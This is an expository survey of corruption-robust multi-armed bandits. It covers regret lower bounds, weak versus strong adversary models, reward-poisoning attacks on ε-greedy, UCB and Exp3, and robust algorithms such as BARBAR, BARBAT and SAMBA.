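# Regret lower bounds and the cost of robustness when an attacker can corrupt feedback

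## Regret, corruption budgets and what the attacker can see

Many learning algorithms act, observe the result and adjust. An advertising system shows an ad and counts clicks; a recommender suggests a restaurant and records the rating. Anyone who can alter those results can steer the algorithm without changing its code. Researchers in corruption-robust learning study how much damage an attacker can do by changing a limited amount of feedback, and how much of that damage no algorithm could prevent.

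The answers are usually bounds on regret, which is how much less the algorithm earned than the best fixed action would have. An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm's regret is at most a certain amount, while a lower bound shows that every algorithm in some class has at least a certain amount of regret on some problem.

### Arms, gaps and regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a corrupted version of the problem, with click fraud as its first example. A platform picks one ad for each page view and earns money if the user clicks. It does not know the click rates, so it has to try ads that may turn out to be poor. A fraudster can exploit this by using a bot to repeatedly run searches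 that bring up a rival's ad, without ever clicking on it. The rival's ad then looks unpopular, and the platform shows the fraudster's ad instead.

Formally, there are K arms (the ads) and a horizon of T rounds (the page views). Each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, which the learner does not know. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. An arm's gap Δ is the best arm's mean reward minus its own, so every play of that arm adds Δ to the regret. If two ads have click rates of 5% and 3%, showing the worse one 10,000 times loses 200 clicks on average.

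This measure uses mean rewards, and much of the literature calls it pseudo-regret. Realised regret compares the rewards that actually came up. Lucky runs can offset disastrous ones in an average, so Lykouris and colleagues prove most of their bounds with high probability and not only in expectation.

### How the standard algorithms choose

The ε-greedy rule is the crudest of the common bandit algorithms. With probability 1 − ε the learner plays the arm with the highest average reward so far, and with probability ε it plays an arm at random. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) notes that regret grows in proportion to T if ε stays constant, since the random plays never stop. With two arms, a gap of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the random plays add an average of 0.025 to regret each round, or 25,000 over a million rounds. Shrinking ε over time avoids this linear growth.

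Better rules track their uncertainty about each arm with a confidence interval, a range around the arm's observed average that contains its true mean with very high probability. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses an interval that extends √(2 log T / n) to either side after n plays, where T is the total number of rounds. For a million rounds, that is about 0.53 after 100 plays and 0.053 after 10,000. This guarantee assumes that the n observations really came from the arm.

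UCB, short for upper confidence bound, plays the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. An arm can rank first because its average reward is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and playing it makes sense in both cases. The interval shrinks as the arm is played more, so a poor arm loses the top rank without a separate rule to eliminate it.

In arm elimination (also called successive elimination), the learner plays all remaining arms in turn. Once the top of one arm's confidence interval falls below the bottom of another's, the learner permanently discards the lower arm.

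The usual regret rates follow from the width of the confidence intervals. To separate an arm with gap Δ from the best one, the learner needs intervals about as narrow as Δ, which takes on the order of log T/Δ² plays. Each play adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about log T/Δ. This grows without bound as Δ goes to zero, but an arm with a tiny gap also adds little regret per play. Slivkins balances the two effects and gets a worst case of about √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the gaps are. For ten arms and a million rounds, √(KT) is roughly 3,200. Both UCB and arm elimination achieve both rates, and neither rate can be improved much when there is no attacker.

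### What the attacker sees

In the corrupted setting, an attacker changes the rewards before the learner sees them. Papers on this setting can seem to contradict each other because they make different choices about when the attacker acts, how the budget counts changes, whether the learner knows the budget, and which rewards they use to compute regret.

The timing of the attack matters most. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner assigns a probability to each arm, nature draws a reward for every arm, and the adversary alters those rewards before the learner draws its arm. This adversary knows the whole history, the current rewards and the learner's probabilities, but not which arm the learner will draw. It is weak only in comparison with a strong adversary, which also knows the arm. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) models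 a strong adversary, which sees the arm the learner has drawn and its reward, then decides what reward the learner will see.

Hiding the current arm from the weak adversary helps only if the learner randomises. UCB and arm elimination, as described above, are deterministic, so an attacker who knows the algorithm and the history can compute the next arm in advance. The weak adversary then has as much information as the strong one. If the learner randomises, the achievable regret rates depend on whether the attacker chooses its corruption before or after seeing the current arm.

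Lykouris and colleagues use the weak model for click fraud, but the strong model may fit better, because a bot can load the page and see the ad before deciding whether to click.

The terminology is inconsistent. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) uses "oblivious" and "targeted" corruption. Wang and colleagues use "medium" and "strong" adversary, or "corruption" and "attack". *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) use "weak" and "strong".

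| Work | Acts before the learner draws its arm (weak) | Acts after seeing the arm (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | adaptive adversary | not in the model |
| Ito | oblivious corruption | targeted corruption |
| Wang and colleagues | medium adversary; corruption | strong adversary; attack |
| Liu and colleagues | weak adversary | strong adversary |
| Di and Gu | weak corruption | strong corruption |

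Two of these terms are easy to misread because papers define them differently. Wang and colleagues use "weak" only for a third adversary, which is oblivious. In most of the bandit literature, an oblivious adversary ignores what the learner has done, but Ito's oblivious attacker sees the learner's current probabilities and reacts to them.

### How the budget counts changes

The corruption budget C caps the total change over all rounds, which can be added up in more than one way. Lykouris and colleagues take the largest change to any arm in each round and sum over rounds. Wang and colleagues sum only the changes to the arm the learner pulled. Suppose an attacker lowers one ad's reward by 0.5 in each of 200 rounds, and the learner shows that ad in half of them. The total is 100 by the first method and 50 by the second, which leaves out changes the learner doesn't observe.

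Liu and colleagues show that choosing how to count corruption is equivalent to choosing when the adversary commits. A strong adversary, which waits to see the arm, is in effect following a plan it could have written beforehand: if arm 1 comes up, subtract this much; if arm 2 comes up, subtract that much. So one can let every adversary commit before the draw and express the strong one's advantage in how its corruption is counted. Only the plan's entry for the arm drawn counts against a strong adversary's budget, while the largest entry counts against a weak adversary's, whichever arm comes up. This more or less settles the bot's case too. Anyone can write the plan "never click on the rival's ad" in advance, and whether it is a weak or a strong attack depends on whether page views on which the rival's ad did not appear count against the fraudster's budget.

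A cruder measure is the number of rounds in which anything changed. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses it for bandits that also receive information about each user, and lets the adversary rewrite both the information and the rewards in up to C rounds. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sum of changes to the pulled arms' rewards is at most the sum of the largest changes in each round, which is at most the number of corrupted rounds. A regret bound of the same form is therefore strongest when C counts only changes to pulled arms. Two bounds stated in terms of C may not be directly comparable, because C may be defined differently in each.

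An algorithm that requires a "known" corruption budget C rarely needs its exact value. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that its guarantee still holds if the learner has only an upper bound on C, although a bound that is too loose can increase the regret. That possible increase is one reason to want a budget-agnostic algorithm, which is given no value for C and whose guarantee depends on the corruption that actually occurred.

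### True rewards or altered rewards

After an attack, regret can be measured on either the true rewards or the corrupted ones. According to Ito, regret should use the corrupted rewards when the corruption changes the outcomes themselves, because the learner actually receives those rewards, and the true rewards when it changes only what the learner observes. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, argue that click fraud and fake reviews belong to the second case, since the aim is to do well on genuine users. Wang and colleagues also measure regret on the true rewards, as do Di and Gu.

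The two versions of regret differ by at most 2C, because the changes can shift the learner's total by at most C and the best arm's total by at most C. The difference matters because some algorithms, of which Exp3 is the best known, guarantee regret of order √T on any sequence of rewards, including one chosen by an attacker. Exp3 keeps this guarantee however large C is when regret is measured on the altered rewards, as Gupta and colleagues observe, but no algorithm can have such a guarantee when regret is measured on the true rewards.

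### Two worlds that look the same

The proof of that last claim uses an idea common to many lower bounds. It constructs two worlds in which different arms are best but the learner sees the same data. The learner's behaviour depends only on that data and its own randomness, so it behaves the same way in both worlds, and that behaviour is wrong in at least one of them.

Without an attacker, the two worlds can be nearly but not exactly the same, and random noise makes them hard to tell apart. Slivkins starts with a single coin that lands heads either 50% or 51% of the time. Any procedure that identifies the coin's bias with 99% reliability in both cases needs more than 625 flips. A version with K arms, one of them better than the rest by an amount of order √(K/T), gives the √(KT) lower bound, because T rounds are too few to find the better arm reliably and missing it adds about √(K/T) regret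 per round.

An attacker can make the two worlds exactly the same, at least for a while. Suppose two arms pay 0.75 and 0.25 in every round. In world A the first arm is the good one, and in world B the second is. The adversary is weak, has a budget of C = 100, and in either world lowers the good arm's reward to 0.25. This costs 0.5 a round, so the money lasts 200 rounds, and during those rounds the learner sees 0.25 whatever it does. (If the payoffs were clicks arriving at rates of 75% and 25%, the adversary would erase two of every three clicks on the good ad, and the figures would hold on average.)

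Let n be the average number of times the learner plays the first arm in these 200 rounds. This average is the same in both worlds, because nothing the learner sees depends on which world it is in. Its expected loss is 0.5 × (200 − n) in world A and 0.5 × n in world B. These losses add up to 100 whatever n is, so at least one of them is 50 or more. A learner that chooses arms by flipping a coin loses 50 on average in each world. One that always plays the first arm loses nothing in world A and 100 in world B.

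Telling the learner the budget, or even the adversary's entire plan, would not help, because the learner still would not know which world it is in and the data cannot reveal it. The bound does not depend on the particular numbers either. Lykouris and colleagues use a gap of 1, where C rounds of confusion force a loss of C/2. Gupta and colleagues use arms with rewards of 0 and 1 and an adversary that swaps them with probability one half in each of the first 2C rounds. They obtain a loss of order C for every C up to T/2, whether or not the learner knows C. The constant depends on how efficiently the adversary uses its budget. In the example above, it could instead move both arms to 0.5, which uses only 0.25 units of budget per round under the largest-change count. The budget would then last 400 rounds and force a loss of 100.

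This lower bound is written Ω(C), meaning that for every algorithm there is some problem on which its regret, measured on the true rewards, is at least a constant times C. The example doesn't support the same bound when regret is measured on the altered rewards, because both arms give a reward of 0.25 in those 200 rounds and choosing either one adds no regret.

How much this matters depends on how hard the problem is without corruption. Over a million rounds with two arms, the worst-case rate √(KT) is about 1,400, so an extra 50 is small by comparison. But if the gap between the arms is 0.5, (log T)/Δ is about 28, so, ignoring constants, the attack adds more regret than learning the best arm would. Even the most careful learner cannot avoid the extra 50, and standard algorithms can lose far more. For example, an early burst of corruption can make arm elimination permanently discard the best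 arm.

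## Attacking ε-greedy and UCB

ε-greedy and UCB never discard an arm for good, but that does not protect them. An attacker who sees each choice can make either algorithm play a bad arm almost all the time, with changes that are tiny next to the harm. Researchers who design such attacks fix the outcome first: the learner must play one chosen arm, the target, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. They then ask for the attack cost, the total change to the rewards that this takes. If the target is not the best arm, a successful attack makes regret grow in proportion to T.

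In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed the first attacks of this kind on ε-greedy and UCB. Their attacker is a strong adversary that can subtract any amount from each reward.

### Lowering every arm except the target

An attacker that knows the mean reward of every arm can use what Jun and colleagues call the oracle attack. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged, and whenever the learner plays a better arm, it subtracts enough from the reward to put that arm's mean slightly below the target's.

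The learner now faces an ordinary bandit problem with fixed means, in which the target is the best arm. Any no-regret algorithm will therefore play the target in almost every round. The attacker corrupts the reward only in the remaining rounds, when the algorithm tries another arm. An algorithm whose regret is of order log T plays each inferior arm on the order of log T times, so the attack cost is also of order log T. The argument does not depend on how the algorithm picks its arms.

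Suppose a platform chooses between two ads with click rates of 75% and 25%, and an attacker wants it to show the second. Erasing every click on the first ad removes 0.75 clicks per showing on average and makes its click rate appear to be zero, so the second ad appears better by 0.25. If the learner shows the ad that appears worse about log T/Δ² times, ignoring constants, it shows the first ad about 220 times in a million rounds. The attacker erases about 165 clicks, and the platform loses about 500,000 clicks.

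The attacker could instead add fake clicks to the second ad until it looked better than the first. This takes at least 0.5 fake clicks per showing, and the platform shows the ad more often as the attack succeeds, so the total comes to about 500,000, or order T. In simulations by Jun and colleagues, the total corruption likewise grows linearly when the attacker raises the target arm's rewards and logarithmically when it lowers the other arm's.

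### When the attacker does not know the means

An attacker who doesn't know the arms' mean rewards could guess a fixed amount and subtract it from every non-target reward. This works only if the amount exceeds the gap between the highest mean and the target arm's mean. If the amount is too small, another arm still looks best and the learner mostly plays that arm. If it is much too large, the attack succeeds but changes the rewards more than necessary.

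In the attack by Jun and colleagues, the attacker sees every true reward, so it can estimate the arms' means as it goes. Against ε-greedy, each time the learner plays a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that arm's observed average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin is twice the amount by which the target's average could plausibly differ from its true mean, once in case the target's rewards have been unusually high so far and once in case they are unusually low later. The target then has the highest average whenever the learner chooses by average, so the learner plays the other arms only when it explores at random.

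Under the usual schedule, the probability of a random play falls in proportion to 1/t, so each arm gets order log T random plays. Each time a non-target arm is played at random, the attacker must lower its reward by roughly that arm's lead over the target, Δ, which with two arms is the same as the gap. The total corruption is of order ΣΔ log T plus a noise term of order σK√(log T), where σ measures the spread of the rewards.

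An attacker must lower rewards further against UCB, because an arm's confidence interval slowly widens while the learner ignores the arm, eventually bringing the learner back. The version that Jun and colleagues attack adds a bonus of 3σ√(log t / n) to the average of an arm with n plays. Their attacker keeps every non-target arm's average a further Δ₀ below the target's, so the learner returns to an arm only while its bonus exceeds Δ₀. This limits each non-target arm to about 9σ² log T/Δ₀² plays. If Δ₀ is about σ, the attacker's total change to the rewards is of order (ΣΔ + Kσ) log T.

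A larger Δ₀ often reduces the total corruption the attacker needs. Doubling Δ₀ cuts the number of non-target plays to about a quarter and at most doubles the corruption needed for each. An attacker who knows T can choose Δ₀ of order σ√(log T). The number of non-target plays then stops growing with T, and the total corruption falls to order Kσ√(log T). Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who does not know T could do as well.

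In their ε-greedy simulation, two arms had means 0.1 apart and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner played the worse arm, which was the attacker's target, 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without the attack. Under attack, it played the better arm only when exploring. With UCB, the learner played the target in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 rounds when there was no attack. Most of the corruption came at the start, when the attacker made a few large changes that lowered the better arm's average so far that the learner kept choosing the target for a very long time.

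### A cheaper attack on UCB

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes a simple attack for the case where the attacker knows T. UCB starts by playing each arm once, so each arm's average is just its one reward, and a single change can put it anywhere. The attacker places each non-target arm's average a little more than 3σ√(log T) below the target's. An arm with one play never gets a larger bonus than that before round T, so with high probability the learner never returns to it. Over a million rounds, 3√(log T) is about 11, so the single reduction needed for each arm is roughly 11σ plus the arm's lead over the target.

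An attacker who does not know T cannot tell in advance how far to lower an arm's average reward. The paper's 2024 version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, solves this by lowering the average further each time the arm is played. After the nth play, the attacker holds it about 3σeⁿ below the target's. The bonus grows so slowly with time that this gap exceeds it after about ½ log log T plays, which rounds up to 2 for a million rounds. The total corruption is of order Kσ√(log T) plus the sum of the leads, up to log log factors.

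In Zuo's simulations of a million rounds, the learner played no non-target arm more than twice. With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 1, the attack changed rewards by a total of 2.4, compared with 129.4 for the attack by Jun and colleagues.

Zuo also proves that no attack on UCB can succeed with much less corruption. If an attack works, the learner plays the target for the last time in a late round, after so many plays that the target's bonus is close to zero. The better arm, with n plays, still has a bonus of 3σ√(log T / n), yet UCB ranks it below the target in that round. Its average must therefore be about Δ + 3σ√(log T / n) below its uncorrupted value. To lower the average of n rewards by that amount, the attacker must change them by n times as much in total, or nΔ + 3σ√(n log T). This total is smallest at n = 1, which is why the best attack concentrates on the first play.

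After allowing for noise, the theorem shows that, for sufficiently large T, an attacker whose total corruption is less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1 fails with probability 0.9, meaning that UCB plays the better of two arms in more than T/26 rounds. This bound has the same order as the total corruption the attack uses, although the constants differ widely, with 0.22 in the bound and 3 in the attack. Zuo finds the same √(log T) order for Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible mean for each arm and plays the arm with the highest draw.

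ε-greedy is harder to attack over long horizons. However low the attacker pushes an arm, the learner keeps trying it at random, so the attacker cannot hold n at 1. If the learner explores each arm with probability c/t in round t, the better arm gets at least about ½c log T random plays. The attacker has to keep the average of all those rewards below the target's, which costs order Δ log T. Zuo's lower bound has this order too, so the 2018 attack on ε-greedy was already about as cheap as possible. It is a little odd that the cruder algorithm does better here, but its exploration ignores the data and an attacker can't switch it off.

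### When rewards must stay between 0 and 1

A reduction of 11σ is possible if the learner accepts any number as a reward, but a platform that records clicks as 0 or 1 would not accept −10. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) requires both the true and the altered rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and the total corruption needed to attack UCB rises to order log T.

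An attacker cannot cancel UCB's bonus if the rewards the learner sees must stay between 0 and 1. In the version Rangi and colleagues study, an arm with n plays by round t gets a bonus of √(8 log t / n), added to its average reward. If n is below log t, the total exceeds 2.8 even if every reward the learner saw from that arm was zero. An arm with many thousands of plays has an average of at most 1 and almost no bonus, so UCB chooses the arm with few plays. Rangi and colleagues prove that for large enough t, UCB plays every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t on any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. For a million rounds, this lower bound is about 13 plays per arm.

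The number of plays protecting UCB, thirteen here, grows with T. An attacker whose total changes grow more slowly than log T can barely move an average over that many rewards, so UCB's regret stays below order T. Zuo's √(log T) bound is consistent with this because it allows a single reward to be arbitrarily low.

Corruption of order log T is also sufficient. Rangi and colleagues use an attack that replaces every non-target reward with 0, like the attacker above who erased every click. It needs no estimates. Against UCB, it requires corruption of order (K − 1) log T/μ², where μ is the target's mean reward, because μ is the gap between the target and the other arms once their rewards are replaced with 0. The required corruption therefore grows rapidly as μ approaches 0.

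### Adding fake records

Erasing clicks still requires control over genuine feedback. A restaurant owner cannot edit other people's reviews, but can register fake accounts and post new ones. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add fake records. The attacker can add them for any arm at any time, as long as the system would accept each fake reward.

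Their attack on UCB waits until a non-target arm has been played order log T times, then adds enough minimum ratings to pull its average below a cautious estimate of the target's. The arm then has so many records, real and fake, that its bonus is too small for UCB to choose it again before round T. If the target's mean is far enough above the minimum rating, order log T fake records suffice. The researchers tested the attack on ten films from the MovieLens ratings data, with the least popular as the target. UCB chose the target in 99.68% of a million rounds, even when the attacker could add at most ten records at a time. When the same fake records were added at random times, UCB chose the target in only 0.02% of rounds.

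An attacker may have access only to the historical data that a platform loads before launch. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon et al., 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for this case when the learner is UCB. If the target's reward is clearly above the minimum, order K log T fake records are enough. If it is close to the minimum, the number rises to order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). With two arms and a million rounds, the increase is from about 28 records to about 30,000, ignoring constants.

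The jump occurs because the attacker cannot push competitors below a target whose average is already at the minimum, so it has to raise the target as well. Genuine ratings dilute the fake high ones, so keeping the target's average z above the minimum for T rounds takes a number of fake records proportional to Tz. Giving the competitors enough minimum ratings to bring their bonuses below z takes order K log T/z² more. The total is smallest when z is of order (K log T/T)^(1/3), and two thirds of the fake records then go to the target. Raising the target's average by a fixed amount would take order T fake records, as in the oracle setting, but the attacker needs fewer here because the required z shrinks as T grows.

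### When the attacker does not know the algorithm

These methods use the learner's selection rule, except for the oracle attack and the overwriting of rewards with zeros. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) shows that an attacker can succeed without knowing either the rule or the arms' mean rewards. Whenever the learner plays a non-target arm, the attacker uses the true rewards so far to estimate the arm's largest plausible lead over the target, and subtracts that amount from the reward. The estimate is the difference between the two arms' average rewards plus a confidence margin for each. The attack works with high probability against any algorithm with regret of order log T, and the total it subtracts is also of order log T.

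The attacker's lack of knowledge does raise the attack cost. In Liu and Shroff's simulations, this attack cost slightly more than the one by Jun and colleagues against ε-greedy and much more against UCB. The extra cost comes from the confidence margins, which the attacker adds to the corruption on every non-target play.

Liu and Shroff also consider a news site that collects clicks all day and updates its algorithm at night. An attacker with access to the stored data can calculate the smallest changes that make the algorithm choose the target next. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 simulated trials, each with 1,000 stored rounds. The Euclidean norm of the changes was less than 10% of that of the stored rewards for ε-greedy and less than 2% for UCB.

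Exp3's guarantee of order √T regret on the altered rewards does not protect it either, because an attacker can exploit that guarantee. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, assume only that the algorithm's regret is of order T^α for some ½ ≤ α < 1. They use losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. If the target arm's loss is always at least ρ below 1, the attacker leaves it unchanged and reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. Each play of another arm then adds at least ρ to the regret, so the learner can make only order T^α/ρ such plays. The total change the attacker makes to the losses is at most of the same order.

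If the target's true loss can be 1, the attacker has to lower it a little to make the target look better than the other arms. This reduction can shrink over time, much as z shrinks with T in the fake-records attack. The total corruption is then of order T^((1+α)/2), which for Exp3 is T^(3/4) instead of √T.

Ma and Zhou also prove a lower bound of order T^α on the total corruption needed by any attacker who must succeed without knowing the algorithm. Their example is a version of Exp3 that adjusts its probabilities slowly. It must observe a total loss of order T^α on an arm before it almost stops choosing that arm. If the arm's true loss is always 0, the attacker must add all of that loss. The bound matches the total corruption used by the attack when the target's loss stays below 1, but in general a gap remains between the two.

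In a simulation where the target arm had a loss of 0.5 and the other arm a loss of 0, Exp3 played the target in 98.5% of a million rounds under attack, compared with 1.5% without the attack. The attack changed the losses by a total of about 14,500. Ma and Zhou ran the same attack on ExpRb, a robust version of Exp3 that takes as input the attack budget it should withstand. ExpRb played the target 98.3% of the time when set to withstand √T, and 63.2% when set to withstand T^0.9. The larger setting raised the total change the attack made to about 368,000, but it also makes ExpRb's regret guarantee useless over a million rounds.

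### Why good learners are cheap to attack

In most of these attacks, the attacker corrupts feedback mainly when the learner plays an arm other than the target. Attacking a learner that explores less therefore takes less corruption, and exploring less is how a learner keeps its regret low when there is no attacker.

ε-greedy with two arms makes the connection almost exact. Without an attack, each random play of the worse arm loses Δ. Under attack, each random play of the better arm costs the attacker about Δ. The learner makes equally many of both on average, so the attack costs about as much as exploration would have cost an undisturbed learner. In the earlier example with ε fixed at 0.1, both amounts are about 25,000. When ε falls in proportion to 1/t, both shrink to order Δ log T. Ma and Zhou's bounds have the same pattern, since a smaller α means both lower regret and a cheaper attack.

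The link holds well beyond ε-greedy. Zuo notes that a strong adversary with a budget of the order of an algorithm's clean regret can force it into linear regret. This is a worst-case statement, and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) identifies reinforcement-learning problems in which no attack with a budget below order T can make a particular no-regret algorithm follow the attacker's chosen behaviour.

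A learner can increase the budget an attacker needs by never reducing its exploration. Zuo proves that a learner that plays every arm with a small fixed probability in every round earns nearly the best possible reward against any attacker whose budget grows more slowly than T. However, this exploration makes regret grow linearly, though at a small rate, even without an attacker.

Sometimes customers do the exploring by continuing to review a restaurant that the app has stopped recommending, and their honest ratings dilute the fake ones. Zeng and colleagues note that when such reviews arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may need a number of fake records proportional to T.

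## Stochastic bandits corrupted before the learner chooses

An attacker that must commit before the learner draws its arm is easier to resist, because the learner can randomise. Since 2018, a series of algorithms has addressed the version of this problem with K arms, a weak adversary and a budget-agnostic learner. The budget C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm. At best, a learner loses order C, which is unavoidable when two arms are indistinguishable, plus the usual log T/Δ per arm. Early algorithms were far from this bound, and recent ones come within a logarithm of it or better. Regret here is measured on the true rewards unless stated otherwise.

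### How a few early rounds ruin arm elimination

Arm elimination never reconsiders a discarded arm, and an attacker can get the best arm discarded by corrupting very little data. Suppose two ads have click rates of 75% and 25% over a million rounds. The learner shows them in turn, so the attacker can predict every play. The attacker erases each click on the first ad and fakes a click whenever the second ad would have had none, so the observed averages are 0 and 1. With the usual interval widths, the learner discards the first ad after 111 plays of each, or 222 rounds, by which point the attacker has used about 167 units of budget. The learner never shows the better ad again and loses about 500,000 clicks.

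If the learner knows C, it can widen each arm's confidence interval by C/n after n plays, since C units of corruption can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n. The learner then keeps the best arm with high probability. But the extra width takes about C/Δ plays to shrink below an arm's gap Δ, so each bad arm adds order C to the regret even if nobody attacks.

### Layers that race

Lykouris and colleagues avoid paying for absent attackers by running two copies of arm elimination. In each round the learner picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise, and only the copy it picks plays an arm and learns from the reward. The attacker commits before this draw, so on average the slow copy receives at most a 1/C share of the corruption, which is one unit over the whole game. Slightly wider intervals are enough to absorb that. (A strong adversary could wait for the slow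 copy's rounds and spend the whole budget on them.)

The fast copy learns quickly but may be wrong. Whenever the slow copy discards an arm, the fast copy discards it too, which limits how long the fast copy can keep playing a bad arm. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy still keeps.

When the attacker's budget C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues use about log T copies of the learning algorithm, called layers, and run layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) in each round. A million rounds require about 20 layers. If C is 1,000, layer 10 runs about once in 1,024 rounds and receives about one unit of corruption. The attacker may corrupt the results of layers that run more often, but when layer 10 discards an arm, those layers discard it too, so the learner doesn't need to know which layer to rely on.

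This protection adds a lot of regret. Ignoring logarithms, layer 10 must play a bad arm about 1/Δ² times before it can discard the arm. Because the layer plays its remaining arms in turn, this takes up to K/Δ² of its own rounds, or about KC/Δ² rounds of the game. If the fooled layers play the bad arm for most of that time, losing Δ per play, the arm adds about KC/Δ to the regret. With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and C = 1,000, the nine bad arms add about 900,000 in total.

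That figure is a pessimistic upper bound because it counts the regret from each bad arm as if the fooled layers played only that arm. It is also useless over a million rounds, since regret cannot exceed 100,000 in that time when every gap is 0.1. The corruption term alone exceeds the largest possible regret until the horizon passes nine million rounds.

### BARBAR: no arm is gone for good

In the regret bound for the layered race, C multiplies the regret from learning. Gupta and colleagues' BARBAR algorithm ("Bad Arms get Recourse") makes C an added term instead. BARBAR works in epochs that grow roughly fourfold in length. It starts each epoch with an estimate of every arm's gap, and gives an arm with estimated gap g about λ/g² plays, where λ is a constant times a logarithm. An arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 therefore gets about 4λ plays, and one with an estimated gap of 0.1 gets about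 100λ. The epoch's length is the sum of these numbers over all arms. In each round, BARBAR draws an arm at random, with probability proportional to its number of plays.

When the epoch ends, BARBAR computes each arm's average from that epoch's rewards alone. It lowers each average slightly as a precaution, takes the highest of the lowered averages, and subtracts each arm's original average from it to get that arm's new gap estimate. The estimate cannot fall below 2^(−m) in epoch m, which prevents any arm from getting too many plays too soon. Even an arm with a very low average gets some plays in the next epoch, so it can recover.

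The random draws prevent the attacker from concentrating on a rarely played arm. An attacker that applies total corruption C in an epoch of N rounds can shift any arm's average by only about 2C/N, because it does not know in which rounds that arm will be played. Some of the error carries over into later epochs through the gap estimates. In the proof, this carried-over error shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch, while the number of plays it can affect grows by a factor of four. The resulting damage therefore halves each epoch and adds up to a constant multiple of the original damage.

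BARBAR's regret is of order KC plus the sum of log² T/Δ over the bad arms. In the example with ten arms, the corruption term falls from 900,000 to 10,000. On the hardest uncorrupted problems, any learner's regret is about √(KT), so a corruption budget of about √(T/K) has little effect on BARBAR's guarantee. With ten arms and a million rounds, this budget is about 316 units.

The factor K is a real weakness of the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues describe a problem in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The attacker changes the good arm's reward to 0 throughout one epoch of about C rounds. All the arms then look equally good, so in the next epoch BARBAR plays each of them as often as it would normally play only the best. That epoch becomes about K times as long, and the learner's regret in it is about (K − 1)C.

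Gupta and colleagues removed the factor K when the learner had extra information, such as the smallest gap, the best arm's mean reward or C. They also removed it when the attacker acted only in an opening stretch of unknown length, by restarting arm elimination each time the number of rounds doubled. It remained open whether a learner could avoid the factor without extra information or such a limit on the attacker.

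Comparisons that ignore constants understate BARBAR's regret, because λ is 1,024 times a logarithm. For ten arms, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the first epoch lasts about 123,000 rounds and plays all the arms equally often. With gaps of 0.1, that epoch alone adds about 11,000 to the regret, more than the 10,000 just given for the corruption term.

### BARBAT: epochs the attacker cannot stretch

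*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) introduces BARBAT, which keeps most of BARBAR but fixes the length of every epoch in advance. Epoch m lasts about K·4^(m−1) rounds, times a logarithm. Each arm still gets about λ/g² plays, except the arm with the highest average in the previous epoch, which gets the remaining rounds. The name BARBAT refers to this exception, in which the best arm "gets Trust".

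To see why this removes K, suppose an attacker wants an arm with gap Δ to look best after an epoch of N rounds. Shifting the averages by about Δ requires total corruption of order ΔN. The next epoch is at most 14/3 times as long, so even if the learner plays the wrong arm throughout, it loses at most about 14/3 × ΔN, a constant multiple of the corruption. Against BARBAR, the same corruption could also make the next epoch much longer.

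Giving one arm so many rounds is risky when the averages are wrong by chance. BARBAT therefore lowers the allowed failure probability in each successive epoch, roughly in inverse proportion to the epoch's length. This adds a regret term of order K/Δ, times logarithms of K and 1/Δ, that does not grow with T. The rest of the regret is of order C plus the same sum of log² T/Δ, and the corruption term in the example is 1,000.

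Epochs also suit a platform that rarely updates its algorithm, like the news site that processes its clicks overnight. Hu and Chen prove that infrequent updates make corruption more damaging. If a learner can update only after each of M batches, on a schedule fixed in advance, its regret on some problem is at least of order T^(1/M)(K + C^(1−1/M)). With four batches, a million rounds, ten arms and C = 1,000, this is about 5,900, ignoring constants.

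### SAMBA: removing a logarithm

The regret bounds of BARBAR and BARBAT have a log² T factor, where an ordinary bandit algorithm has log T. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) removes the extra logarithm with SAMBA, an existing algorithm not designed with attackers in mind. SAMBA stores only the probability of playing each arm. When it plays an arm other than the current leader and receives reward R, it multiplies that arm's probability by 1 + αR, where α is a step size. When it plays the leader, it lowers the probability p of every other arm by αRp²/q, where q is the leader's probability. On average, p changes by αp² times the difference between that arm's mean reward and the leader's, so it rises only if the arm is better than the leader.

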